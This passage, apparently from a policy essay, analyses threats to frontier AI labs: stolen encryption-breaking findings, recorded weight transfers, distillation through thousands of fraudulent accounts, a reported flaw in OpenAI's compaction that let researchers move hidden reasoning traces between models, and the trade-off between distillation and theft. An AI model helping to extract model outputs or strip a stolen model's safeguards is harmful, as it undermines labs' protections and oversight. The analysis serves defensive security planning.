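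Faisal describes the labs' discoveries as a possible threat to encryption, whereas Mehta writes that the companies had developed software that could break certain encryption standards. The difference matters because a thief could use working software at once, while experts might need months to turn a mathematical result into an attack.

In either form, the information would probably be far smaller than a set of weights, so limits on outgoing data would do little to stop it from leaking. Protecting it depends on who can read it and whether they can be trusted, which RAND's scale for algorithmic insights addresses. A rating of SL3 for weights is therefore very little evidence of how secure these findings are.

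Methods for breaking encryption are also valuable in a way that most AI research is not, because they can be used on messages collected years earlier. The NSA says that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it later. A state that stole such a method could use it on those stored messages, even if the senders have since moved to better encryption. Patching systems after the theft would protect only new messages.

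The recordings might include the labs' own transfers of model weights, which they have to send between data centres. Someone who recorded an encrypted transfer might be able to read it later if the encryption turned out to be weak. This is less of a risk for a company that releases a better model every few months, since the recorded one would lose much of its value in the meantime. But a model with dangerous abilities could still do harm when it was no longer the best.

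### Distillation gets round the vault

A lab at SL5 would still have to sell its models' answers, and a competitor could still train its own model on them, a practice called distillation. In September 2026, US agencies warned about distillation by six Chinese firms.

The method is hard to distinguish from ordinary use. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. A low limit for each customer would inconvenience that programmer, and companies using the method could avoid it by opening more accounts. A lab therefore has to look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment details or thousands of similar questions.

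A competitor learns more from a model's reasoning than from its final answers. If a model solves a difficult problem in 3,000 words of working and then gives a one-line answer, only the working shows how to reach the solution. Labs therefore have a reason to hide the full working from customers.

The security company Xint found a flaw in OpenAI's process for compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue it. The flaw let researchers move reasoning traces, the records of a model's working, from one model to another. Townsend (2026) explains in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that this could have made distilling a rival model cheaper. Even perfect protection of OpenAI's weights would not have helped, because exploiting the flaw did not require access to them.

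Distillation is more limited than stealing a model's weights. A competitor distilling a model needs chips and a reasonably good model of its own to train, and usually copies only the abilities its questions cover. It also needs access to the better model, so a lab can protect a model from distillation by withholding it, as Anthropic tried to do with Mythos Preview. A thief can still steal the weights of a withheld model.

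For models already on sale, distillation and stealing the weights are partly substitutes, which creates an awkward problem for the labs. Suppose a copy of a model is worth $500 million to a foreign company. Distillation captures 70 per cent of that value and costs $20 million, for a gain of $330 million. Stealing the weights costs $100 million and works half the time, for an expected gain of $150 million, so the company chooses distillation.

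Now suppose the lab gets better at detecting distillation, so that distillation captures only 20 per cent of the value and costs $50 million. The gain from distillation falls to $50 million, and theft becomes the better choice even though it is no easier or more profitable than before. This is the reasoning behind Anthropic's warning in its August Risk Report.

One weakness of the argument is that many companies that can open fake accounts cannot run a spy or break into a secure network, so they could not turn to theft if distillation were blocked. The argument is more persuasive where an intelligence agency is willing to steal on a company's behalf, or where the company can hire someone who already works at the lab. An agency might also want the weights however well distillation works, because having them would let it remove the model's safeguards and run the model in secret.

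A lab that makes distillation harder should strengthen the protection of its weights at the same time. If it waits, some of its most capable competitors will have a new reason to steal the weights before the lab has new defences against them. Letting competitors distil a model so that they have less reason to steal it would be a poor policy, since many of them would never have attempted a theft.
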